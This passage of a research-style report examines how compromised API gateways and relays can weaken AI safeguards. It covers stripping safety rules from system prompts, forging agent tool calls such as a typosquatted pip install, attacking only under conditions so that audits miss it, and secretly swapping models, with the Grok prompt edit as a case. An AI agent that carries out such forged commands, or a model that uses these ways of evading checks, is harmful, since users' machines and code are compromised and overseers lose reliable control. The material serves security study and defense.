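A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means it refuses more readily, whether or not the request is unsafe.

The system prompts mainly changed the decision criterion, c. It averaged 0.302 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 under prompts that put answering first, and it increased in all 13 models. The effect on sensitivity, d′, was much smaller. It averaged 2.46 under the answer-first prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence, whereas individual models ranged from 0.98 to 4.08.

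For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about average for the study, the two formulas imply that replacing a refusal-first prompt with an answer-first one would cut refusals of unsafe requests from about 82% to 74%, and refusals of safe requests from about 7% to 4%. The model would still refuse most unsafe requests.

A hostile prompt might do more damage than the ones tested, because many of the answer-first prompts told the model to answer only when a request was safe, and an attacker wouldn't include that condition. The main analysis left out the runs with no system prompt, so it measures the effect of replacing a prompt better than the effect of deleting one. The evidence is weaker for the newest commercial models, because the researchers tried GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

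In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the activations of 17 open models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, with and without each of 20 system prompts. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. They counted the layers in which the pattern of activations had clearly changed. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that gave the model a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50% of the layers on average, and prompts about formatting changed 45%. Safety prompts changed only 7%, which was statistically no different from the 5% for prompts that said almost nothing.

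This seems to conflict with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that prompts about refusal have a consistent effect. The most likely explanation is that Usama and Chang used 100 general questions, which tested things like factual recall and reasoning, and an instruction to refuse harmful requests has little effect on those. Their measure is also insensitive to small changes, and a small internal change might be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

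If that is right, removing a persona or a formatting rule would change nearly every answer, but removing a safety rule would change only the few conversations where the rule applies. A company that checked a sample of everyday answers for tampering could easily miss the missing safety rule.

### The change to Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic." The company said that the change was unauthorised and broke internal policies.

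Grok began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that the episode lasted a few hours and gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

xAI said that whoever made the change had got round its code review for prompts. Neowin (2025) reports that the company didn't name the person, but introduced new procedures to stop employees from changing prompts without review. It also started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. This wasn't the first such case, since The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

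In this case, an insider changed the company's own copy of the prompt, and the serving system delivered it as usual. No gateway was breached, but the case is still good evidence of what an edit can do, because the model received the new text just as it would have if an attacker had inserted it at a gateway. A few words were enough to alter replies to unrelated questions on a large public service, without any change to the weights.

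People noticed quickly because the edit was crude and Grok's replies were public. The furniture shop's conversations are private, and each customer sees only one of them, so a changed refund limit might go unnoticed for much longer.

A strange answer can also be hard to trace to a particular edit. Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll the same month, and The Decoder wrote that xAI hadn't said whether the 14 May change was responsible. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another episode two months later, after which xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions.

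xAI's new controls would do little against a compromised gateway. Code review protects the copy of the prompt that the company stores, and publication lets outsiders read that copy. An attacker at the gateway would change the text after it had left storage, and the version on GitHub would still look correct. To catch this, the company would have to compare the stored prompt with the text that actually reached the weight-holding tier.

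### Protections that depend on the gateway

An attacker who removes the system prompt also removes any rule that exists only there. In one of API7's examples, the gateway adds the instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the client's request contains no such rule. An attacker who controls that gateway can therefore decide whether the model receives the instruction.

Large developers keep some rules in the prompt too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a policy in the system message sets out when the model must ask the user for confirmation while operating a computer. OpenAI trained the model to follow such policies, but put the policy itself in the text so that OpenAI could update it quickly and API customers could adapt it. OpenAI had relied partly on cautious prompts to keep earlier models from overwriting users' files, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without them.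 An attacker who edits prompts can therefore delete the confirmation policy but can't undo the training on overwriting files.

Many services also use text filters. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) defines a text monitor as a second language model that reads the main model's input and output. It doesn't need the main model's weights, so a company can run it at the gateway or on a separate server that the gateway calls. Either way, the filter works only if the gateway sends it the right text and acts on its verdict. A text filter called by the servers that hold the weights doesn't have this weakness.

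What an attacker can change depends on whose gateway they control. An attacker at a third-party relay can change what the customer sent, but the model provider applies its own filters and adds any instructions later, on machines the attacker hasn't reached. An attacker in the provider's own front end could interfere with any of those steps that run there.

### Protections that stay with the weights

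A model learns to refuse certain requests during training. This behaviour is stored in its weights, so it remains even if an attacker removes the system prompt, provided that the request still goes to the same model. Developers measure it by testing the model with the other safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's tests of this kind, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to severe biological requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943.

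The difference is larger for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The protection left after an attacker disables everything in the token-only tier therefore depends heavily on the model. These tests also don't show how the models would behave under a hostile system prompt, which carries more authority than a user's message.

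Developers have recently added probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations and estimate whether the conversation is harmful. The activations exist only on the machines that run the model, so a gateway that handles only text can't run a probe or directly supply it with false activations. An attacker can still change the request, but the probe then reads the activations that the changed request produces.

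Anthropic's classifiers have moved from checking only text to also checking the model's internal activations. The first generation read the text of inputs and outputs separately and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of a probe and a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. This system adds about 1% to computation, and testers found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it. It builds on *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation.

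Google and OpenAI have made similar changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger models in that family, with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer during generation. Stopping the answer is a stronger protection than sending a warning to the gateway, because the gateway can't pass on text that the model never generated.

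Developers say they use probes mainly for cost and accuracy, so protection against a compromised gateway may be a side benefit. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a probe into the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. They set both their probe and a text monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and the text monitor caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one additional GPU reduced SGLang's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

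Many of these systems still use text at a later stage. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by sending the roughly 8% of cases in which the probe was unsure to a separate language model. If that model gets its text from the gateway rather than from the servers that hold the weights, a compromised gateway can send it text that differs from what the main model processed. Anthropic has described the order of its checks but not which machines run its text classifier, so outsiders can't tell where the classifier gets its text.

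Some learned protections also need information from outside the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers risky, and to apply stricter limits for users under 18. To apply these rules correctly, the model needs a signal that the account is risky or the user is under 18. Producing that signal starts with identifying the account, which the gateway normally does. OpenAI's systems that look for suspicious patterns across several conversations may also depend on the gateway, because they need information about which conversations belong together.

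None of the checks that stay with the weights would restore the furniture shop's £50 refund limit. Developers train refusals and probes to prevent serious harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they don't know what each shop allows, so an operator's own rules are the most exposed. The shop can protect its money by enforcing the limit in the software that pays refunds, which doesn't take instructions from the system prompt. The model could still promise a customer £180, and the shop would have to decide whether to honour that promise.

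## Rewriting answers and tool calls

An attacker who controls a gateway or relay can change the model's answers as well as the customer's requests. The harm depends on whether a person or an agent program receives the answer. A changed sentence can mislead a person, though they may doubt it or check it elsewhere. An agent program may run a changed tool call before anyone has read it.

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's answer into the text the programmer reads and the structured field the agent carries out. In the systems they study, only the structured field determines what the agent does next, so an attacker can change the action and leave a sensible explanation in place. As Xie and colleagues point out, a coding agent's tool calls have the same authority as the programmer who runs it. If the programmer can read a private file or publish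 code without entering another password, a forged tool call usually can too.

### One altered command

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example reaches its model through a dishonest relay. The model finds that the build fails because a library is missing. Its answer explains this and includes a tool call to run "pip install requests", which installs a popular Python library. The relay changes "requests" to "reqeusts", the name of a malicious package that the attacker has already uploaded to the public index. The two spellings come from an example by Liu and colleagues, which *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) repeats in a detailed account of their study.

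| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The request, and its own answer with the correct name |
| Relay | The correct command and the altered one |
| Agent program | A valid call to one of its tools, with the misspelt name |
| Programmer | The model's explanation, and the misspelt command if the agent asks for approval |
| Package index | An ordinary download of a package that it hosts |

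Only the relay has both versions. TLS doesn't reveal the change, because both encrypted connections work as they should. A filter that blocks downloads from unknown websites doesn't stop the bad package, because it comes from the same trusted index as the good one. The package can run its own code during installation, and it stays on the machine after the programmer stops using the relay.

The relay can hide the change from the provider. The agent resends the conversation, including the altered command, with its next request, so the provider could compare that command with what the model wrote. But the request passes through the same relay, which can restore the correct spelling first.

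### Four kinds of attack

Liu and colleagues sort the attacks open to a malicious relay into four classes:

- **Payload injection.** The relay rewrites a tool call but keeps the tool's name and the expected format. For example, it might replace the web address of an installer with an attacker's address.
- **Dependency-targeted injection.** The relay swaps the name of a software package in an install command, as in the example above.
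- **Conditional delivery.** The relay behaves honestly until a chosen condition holds, and only then rewrites a tool call.
- **Secret exfiltration.** The relay changes nothing, but searches the traffic for passwords and keys and keeps what it finds.

The first three attacks alter the answer, so a trace reaches the customer's machine, even if nobody there recognises it. Secret exfiltration leaves the answer unchanged, so Liu and colleagues used canaries to look for it.

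### Whether agents run the altered command

To see how agent programs handle forged tool calls, Liu and colleagues built a relay that could carry out all four attacks. They sent 1,000 tool-calling requests per attack through each of four programs: OpenClaw, OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether the answer matched what the provider had sent. The altered calls arrived in a valid form in 100% of the payload injections and 99.6% of the package swaps. The programs therefore accepted the format, but a permission prompt or a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, might still have stopped the command.

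*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* also records what the agents did. The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each into three real bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. They replayed recorded model answers so that any change in behaviour came from the malicious call and not from the model's usual variation. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode ran every malicious call in all the permission modes tested.

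Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading, but the researchers found that only an instruction in the prompt enforces this. The relay inserts its command after the model has read the prompt, so the instruction doesn't stop the command. Other modes ask a model to review risky actions first, but in this experiment the review requests went through the same relay, which could tamper with them too.

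The study didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so its results don't show that an attentive programmer would let the commands through. The share of tasks that the agent completed fell by less than one percentage point with two of the four models tested and by about seven points with the other two, so a programmer who only checked whether the bug was gone would usually see nothing wrong.

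An attacker can also alter the code that the agent writes rather than its commands. Luo and colleagues changed fixes for real bugs in Django, a widely used program for building websites. In 69% of cases, the altered fix passed the project's public tests but failed a hidden security check. On APPS, a larger collection of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness. Public tests mostly check that a program does what it should, which an insecure program can still do. Such a weakness could do more lasting damage than a malicious command, because the programmer may publish the code and pass the weakness on to everyone who uses it.

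Attackers have this opportunity in many applications. Luo and colleagues examined the 60 applications that send the most traffic through OpenRouter. A custom model address would make sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users enter a custom address or their own key.

### Testing 428 relays

Liu and colleagues also measured how many relays misbehave in practice. They bought access to 28 relays from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected 400 free relays from public online communities.

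*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* tested each relay by opening an account and sending it work from a coding agent in a sandbox. The researchers randomly selected the work from their own tasks and from TerminalBench 2.0, a public test of command-line skills, so the agent had reason to run commands, install packages and edit files. The sandbox carried out every tool call that came back and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible attacks and confirmed attacks. The researchers counted a relay as injecting code only if a returned tool call contained an attacker-controlled command or package.

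| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two relays with conditions are among the eight free ones that injected code. The wallet held less than $50 of Ether.

The injection rate was 3.6% for paid relays and 2% for free ones, but the paid sample is too small to show that paid relays are worse. Even if the 28 paid relays had been a random sample, one case among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of credential theft among them doesn't show that paid relays are safer, either. If paid relays used stolen credentials as often as the free ones did, a sample of 28 would still contain no case about 30% of the time.

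Credential leaks are also harder to attribute to a particular relay than injections are. Relays often buy access from other relays, and *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that any company in such a chain could have leaked the planted credential. It is similarly difficult to trace which company in the chain altered a tool call, but the customer still receives the malicious command from the relay they chose.

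### Leaked keys and decoy relays

Even an honest relay can expose its customers if it uses a stolen key or passes requests to an unsafe server. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to see how this happens.

In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where relay operators gather. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a relay operator, an unrelated stranger or someone further along a chain had used the key.

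In the second, they set up decoy relays on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses, with weak passwords or known flaws. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of that may have been routine scanning, but other relays then began sending their customers' requests through the decoys. In total, the decoys processed about two billion tokens. The traffic contained 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

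The owners of those machines had probably never heard of the decoys, yet the researchers could have sent commands to all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), Codex was running in what users call "YOLO mode", in which it carries out commands without asking. A criminal in the same position would have needed no disguise or special timing. The researchers say they kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

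A smaller experiment had a similar result. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes a decoy model server that a researcher wrote about in the diary of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet. Automated scanners found the server, and directories of free AI services listed it under the names of popular models. A real coding agent then connected and sent its conversation history, a file listing and a description of the tools it could run. The researcher sent no commands back. One session on one server is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it suggests that Liu and colleagues' results with decoys weren't due to chance.

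The 91% figure comes from people whose requests had ended up on badly secured relays, and other programmers may be more careful. Approving each command individually puts a real obstacle in the attacker's way, but it is a weak defense against a package name with two letters swapped.

### Why testing misses conditional attacks

A relay that attacks every customer will soon be caught, so a careful attacker has good reason to attack rarely or selectively. Suppose a relay alters a fraction p of its answers at random. The chance that n test requests all come back clean is:

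(1 − p)ⁿ

If the relay alters one answer in 1,000, an auditor who sends 200 requests will miss the attack about 82% of the time, since 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. The auditor would need to send about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a customer, one malicious command may be enough to let the attacker take over the machine. A coding agent that makes 200 requests a day through this relay has an 18% chance of receiving an altered answer on a given day, and a 98% chance over 20 working days.

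A study by Wu and colleagues illustrates these limits. They examined 3,332 answers to requests for code and set-up instructions and found no confirmed cases of injected content. If the answers were independent, this would put the rate of detectable injection below 0.09% with 95% confidence. But the answers came from 20 relays, none of which supplied more than about 200. For a single relay, 200 clean answers rule out only rates above about 1.5%.

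These calculations assume that attacks happen at random, but the two conditional relays that Liu and colleagues found didn't attack at random. One began injecting code only after the first 50 requests. If it counted requests separately for each account, an auditor could open 1,000 accounts, send ten requests through each, and receive 10,000 clean answers. The other relay attacked only YOLO mode sessions in projects that used Rust or Go. An auditor who tested it only with Python projects would never have seen an attack, however many requests they sent.

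A relay could also wait for a particular tool, a word in the prompt, a time of day or a customer's account. An outside auditor can't meet a condition tied to one company's account. The company has a better chance if it runs tests from its own account on its usual kind of work, but a relay may still be able to distinguish the tests from real use. The count of two conditional relays is a minimum because it includes only relays whose conditions the researchers happened to meet. Those two may also have had other conditions that the tests never met.

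The requests Wu and colleagues sent were particularly unlikely to meet such conditions. Each was a separate question with no long history or secrets, and their program never ran the commands it received. Their clean result is therefore compatible with the attacks Liu and colleagues saw.

The researchers also sent requests that offered a harmless dummy tool but told the model not to use it. Four relays returned calls to the tool anyway, 30 in all, including 24 from a single relay. The official APIs returned none. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the forbidden calls had stopped. The calls may have come from an error in translating between API formats, and nothing shows that they were attacks. But a customer who had tested only in the second round would have concluded that these relays respected the restriction.

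### What the sample says about established gateways

Liu and colleagues sampled relays from a market that exists partly because some people can't buy directly from model developers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic doesn't offer its service in China, but access to Claude is easy to find on Taobao. Anonymous sellers there have less to lose than a company with a reputation to protect. Most of the relays in the study came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on one of two open-source templates. The researchers excluded invitation-only relays and those for large companies. *The Cost of Proxies* calls the result a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to have problems.

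The figure of nine in 428 therefore can't be used to estimate how often well-known services such as OpenRouter, which the study didn't test, alter tool calls. Wu and colleagues selected services with English websites, public prices and card or PayPal payments, and found no confirmed injection. The difference could come from their choice of services or just as easily from their simpler requests, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that such services are safer.

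An established gateway can still alter tool calls. A reputable operator has strong reasons not to, but an intruder doesn't. The malicious code in LiteLLM, for example, could have rewritten tool calls for every user of an infected gateway, although LiteLLM reported only stolen secrets.

Programmers who connect directly to a model developer avoid relays, but their tool calls still pass through the developer's own gateway. An intruder there could reach these programmers' agents and choose a few targets among a very large number of users. None of these studies looked for such an intruder. Wu and colleagues used the official APIs only as a reference and sent them too few requests to reveal a rare or targeted attack.

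Unlike a relay's customers, a developer controls both ends of the path. Its weight-holding servers could record the tokens they produce, and a separate system could compare that record with the text that leaves the gateway. An intruder confined to the gateway couldn't alter the record. Checking only a sample of answers, like sending test requests, could miss an attack on a single customer, so the developer would need to check every answer that contains a tool call.

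## Sending requests to a different model

An attacker who controls a router can change the answer a customer receives by sending the request to a different model, without editing the request or the response. This is model substitution if nobody tells the customer. The only sign the customer could notice is that the answers may be a little worse than they should be, since the attacker hasn't forged any commands or removed any instructions.

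### How a model name leads to a server

In a typical service, the router uses two tables to find servers for the model name in a request, such as "claude-fable-5-2". The first table matches the name to an exact version, and the second lists the servers that have loaded that version's weights. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, reflects the first lookup. One field in a response can repeat the name that the customer sent, while another gives the "resolved ID" of the model that took over.

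An attacker can interfere at several points:

| What the attacker changes | Whose requests go elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The model field in a request | Anyone's, down to a single request |
| The entry that links a name to a version | Everyone who uses that name |
| The entry that links a version to its servers | Everyone whose requests need that version |
| A saved routing decision | One conversation, from the next turn on |

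Some services save their decisions about where to send a conversation. After a conversation moves to a fallback model, Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation so far with the name of the model that answered. For about an hour, it sends later turns straight to that model.

A change to the server entry is probably the hardest for the provider to notice. The version label stays correct, so the gateway's logs and the bill match what the customer asked for. Only the servers' own records show which weights they loaded.

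Customers can't rely on the model name in the response to detect a substitution, because the gateway controls it. Wu and colleagues found that the relays they tested mostly returned the requested model name, although in the first round nine of the 20 gave measurably different answers from the official API.

A router can send requests only to models already running on servers it can reach, or to outside services it has the credentials and network access to call. A relay often has accounts with many providers, so it can send requests to many different models. A router in a large developer's front end may be able to reach only that developer's own models, if the network blocks other connections.

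### What can take the model's place

Cai and colleagues list several kinds of substitute, to which an older version of the same model is an obvious addition:

- A smaller model from the same family costs less to run and has a similar style.
- A quantised copy stores the same weights at lower precision, for example in 8 bits each instead of 16. It needs less memory, and its answers are usually very similar.
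- A fine-tuned copy has had extra training, which may change its behaviour on only a few subjects.
- A model from another developer may be far cheaper, especially if anyone can download its weights.

The router can send only some requests to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model for all requests from mixing in answers from a weaker one, and notes that either can result from a configuration mistake, cost-cutting or deceit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely test questions and sends only those to the real model, which would undermine many statistical tests for substitution.

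Wu and colleagues may have seen dilution at a relay that charged the official price for GPT-6 Astra. The relay gave normal answers in the first round of tests. In the second, it answered the same question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly some of the time, and at other times answered that the prize hadn't been awarded yet. This would happen if an older model handled part of the traffic, but the researchers couldn't identify which model had answered.

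### Keeping the price difference

The simplest gain is money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the company's cheapest model at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, between the two.

Suppose a customer sends 1,000 requests a day through a relay and pays the official price for Fable 5.2. Each request has 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so the daily total is 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

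| Model that answers | Input | Output | Daily cost to the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

The customer pays $120 whichever model answers. If the relay sends a share r of the requests to Haiku, it keeps:

r × ($120 − $1.50)

Replacing every answer would earn it $118.50 a day, or about $3,555 in a 30-day month. Replacing a tenth of them would earn $11.85 a day and be much harder to notice.

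A relay could use these savings to offer a large discount. If it charged half the official price, it would collect $60 a day from the same customer and break even by sending about 51% of the requests to Haiku. An honest relay that paid list prices would lose $60 a day at that discount. The price gap between the two models is smaller for some kinds of work. Haiku costs five times as much for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, which reduces the price ratio from 80 to 16. Fable also costs only $0.20 per million tokens for text reused from its cache.

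An intruder in a developer's own gateway couldn't keep this money, because the customer pays the developer. But if customers are billed for the model named in the request, the intruder could in principle profit by paying for Haiku and having the router send their own requests to Fable. They would get $120 worth of answers a day for $1.50 and could resell those answers. The published audits contain no example of this.

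### The shadow API audit

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for substitution in what they call shadow APIs, which are relays that get around a developer's regional restrictions and don't document where their answers come from. The definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

The researchers found the addresses of shadow APIs in code published with papers from two 2024 conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects that used them. They identified 17 services, which 187 research papers had relied on, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences and journals. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since closed.

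From September to December 2025, the team tested three popular services, labelled A, E and H. They bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each service, making 24 combinations, and sent the same questions to the services and the official APIs.

In mathematics and science, average accuracy was lower than the official results by 2.6 percentage points through service E, 6.5 through H and 9.8 through A. Some individual losses were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through A than through Google on a set of competition mathematics problems. On questions from US medical licensing exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% right through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services.

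Harmfulness scores were higher through the services than through the official API in some tests and lower in others. The researchers disguised harmful requests and had another model score the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. When they encoded the requests as Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, GPT-5-mini's answers scored 0.04 through A and 0.02 through the official API. When they reversed the letters, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored about 0.67 through the three services and 0.90 through the official API. A safety researcher who used one of these services could therefore have underestimated the risk from the real model. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the services used a weaker model, or gave the same model less time to reason, so it couldn't decode the request well enough to give a harmful answer.

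To find out which models were answering, Zhang and colleagues used fingerprinting, which compares replies to chosen questions with the known habits of different models. Eleven of the 24 combinations matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but poorly. These are some of the mismatches:

| Model sold | Service | Closest match | Price compared with the official one |
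|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | The same |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 9% higher |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | More than seven times as high |

The researchers tested the method on six set-ups where they knew the answer, and it wrongly flagged an honest one in 3% of trials. Eleven false alarms in 24 are therefore very unlikely, but the identity of the substitute is less certain. GPT-5 accessed through A and E resembled GLM-4-9B, yet its score on the competition problems fell by only 2 to 8 points, and a model that small should have done much worse. The sellers may have mixed real GPT-5 answers with others, or used a model that wasn't in the researchers' reference set.

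Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, had the correct fingerprint at all three services where its medical score fell sharply. The researchers suspect that the sellers used the real model but cut its reasoning to save money. Since the three scores were almost identical, the services might also have shared a supplier or mishandled the same setting in the researchers' requests. The audit is strong evidence that customers didn't get the official service, but weaker evidence of what they got instead.

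In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) also found large differences among ten commercial gateways. They trained a classifier that recognised 97% of official GPT-5 answers as coming from GPT-5. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The classifier recognised at least 89% of the answers from five of them, but only 13% from another.

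Changed instructions can also produce a gap. In a pilot test, Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about refusals from their own requests, and Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40. A relay that adds or removes a system prompt could therefore appear to have swapped the model.

Paying more offers only weak protection. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten low-price relays and two of ten that charged the official price or more, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but they compared only three services, which is too few to rule out a link.

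All these studies tested companies that sell access, so the likely culprits are dishonest or careless sellers. None of the studies found an intruder who had changed the routing at an honest company.

### What an intruder could gain

An intruder who can't collect the price difference may have other reasons to change the routing. The audits contain no confirmed case of the uses below, though the first requires only the ability to choose a model.

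An intruder could make one company's results worse by sending only its requests to a weaker model. The damage would depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions and GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%, but on competition mathematics Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. A customer who checked only easier work might not notice the change.

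Current models can also differ widely in performance. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, Anthropic reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. If an attacker secretly sent a company's Fable 5.2 requests to Opus 5.5, the company could get about half as many acceptable projects and might blame its own instructions.

Developers sometimes run versions of a model with different restrictions. For example, Anthropic lets approved security teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 for advanced cybersecurity work that Fable 5.2's safeguards would block. Some part of the service has to check that an account is approved. If the gateway or router does this and the servers trust its decision, an intruder who compromises it could send their own requests to the less restricted version without copying its weights. This attack would fail if the servers checked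 the approval themselves, or if the safeguards ran beside the weights and applied to everyone.

**Steering chosen customers to an altered model.** The attacker first needs a model that usually behaves normally but, for example, adds a security flaw to code written for a particular company. A dishonest relay could run one on a rented server. An intruder at a developer would need either a way to call an outside server or an altered model already on the developer's machines. Some providers let customers fine-tune models and run them on the provider's servers, so an intruder might prepare the model through an ordinary account and then route the victim's requests to it.

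Sending requests to an altered model would be harder to catch than rewriting answers at the gateway. The altered model produces the harmful text, so a developer who compared the servers' output with what left the gateway would find no difference. The developer would also have to check that the right model had produced the output.

### Anthropic's routing error

According to Anthropic's postmortem, the routing error of August 2025 affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The company describes a wrong server configuration, not a different model, so the answers would have carried the correct model name even though they were worse.

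About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many more, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. Misrouting was much less common on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August and deployed a fix 30 days after the error began. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September and was still rolling out to Bedrock when the postmortem appeared.

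Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay:

- Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.
- Two other faults, introduced on 25 and 26 August, caused different symptoms on different platforms.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.
- Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine load-balancing change.

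An intruder could exploit most of these. Redirecting one company's traffic might affect far fewer than 0.8% of requests and produce only a handful of complaints, which would look like ordinary dissatisfaction. Anthropic has said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Those tests should catch a broad error sooner but would miss a rule that applied only to one customer's account.

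### When the provider discloses the switch

A request can be sent to a different model without deceiving the user. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that check for dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. In most Claude applications, a flagged cybersecurity request goes to Opus 4.8 and a flagged biology request goes to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's support pages, the user sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered.

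Customers who use the API have to turn this feature on. They can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three themselves from the list Anthropic permits for the model they requested. The response includes the name of the model that answered, the point where one model took over from another, and a list of every attempt. Anthropic charges for each billed attempt at the price of the model that ran it, so it doesn't charge Fable's price for an Opus answer.

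The technology news site Tech Jack Solutions reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had reversed a policy of invisible safeguards for Claude Fable 5. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly moved to Opus 4.8. Previously, the quality of the answers would have dropped without notice.

Customers can learn about the provider's own choices from these labels, but the labels pass through the gateway like the rest of the answer. An attacker there could delete the fallback marker and put Fable's name back. The attacker could also add a false marker to an answer from a cheaper model, so that the customer would mistake the switch for a routine safety fallback. A customer who sees fallbacks on harmless requests sent through a relay can check whether the fallbacks still occur when the same requests go directly to Anthropic.

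## Detecting a swapped model from its answers

A gateway that swaps the model can also fake the model name on the answer, so a customer who suspects a swap has to examine the text of the answers. One answer proves very little, because a model can answer the same question in many ways. But models differ in how often they use particular words, and a statistical test can detect these differences over many answers.

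Let P_spec be the probability distribution over the answers that the claimed model might give to a prompt, and let P_alt be the corresponding distribution for some other model. The auditor collects answers from the API and tests the hypothesis that they all come from P_spec against the alternative that some or all come from P_alt.

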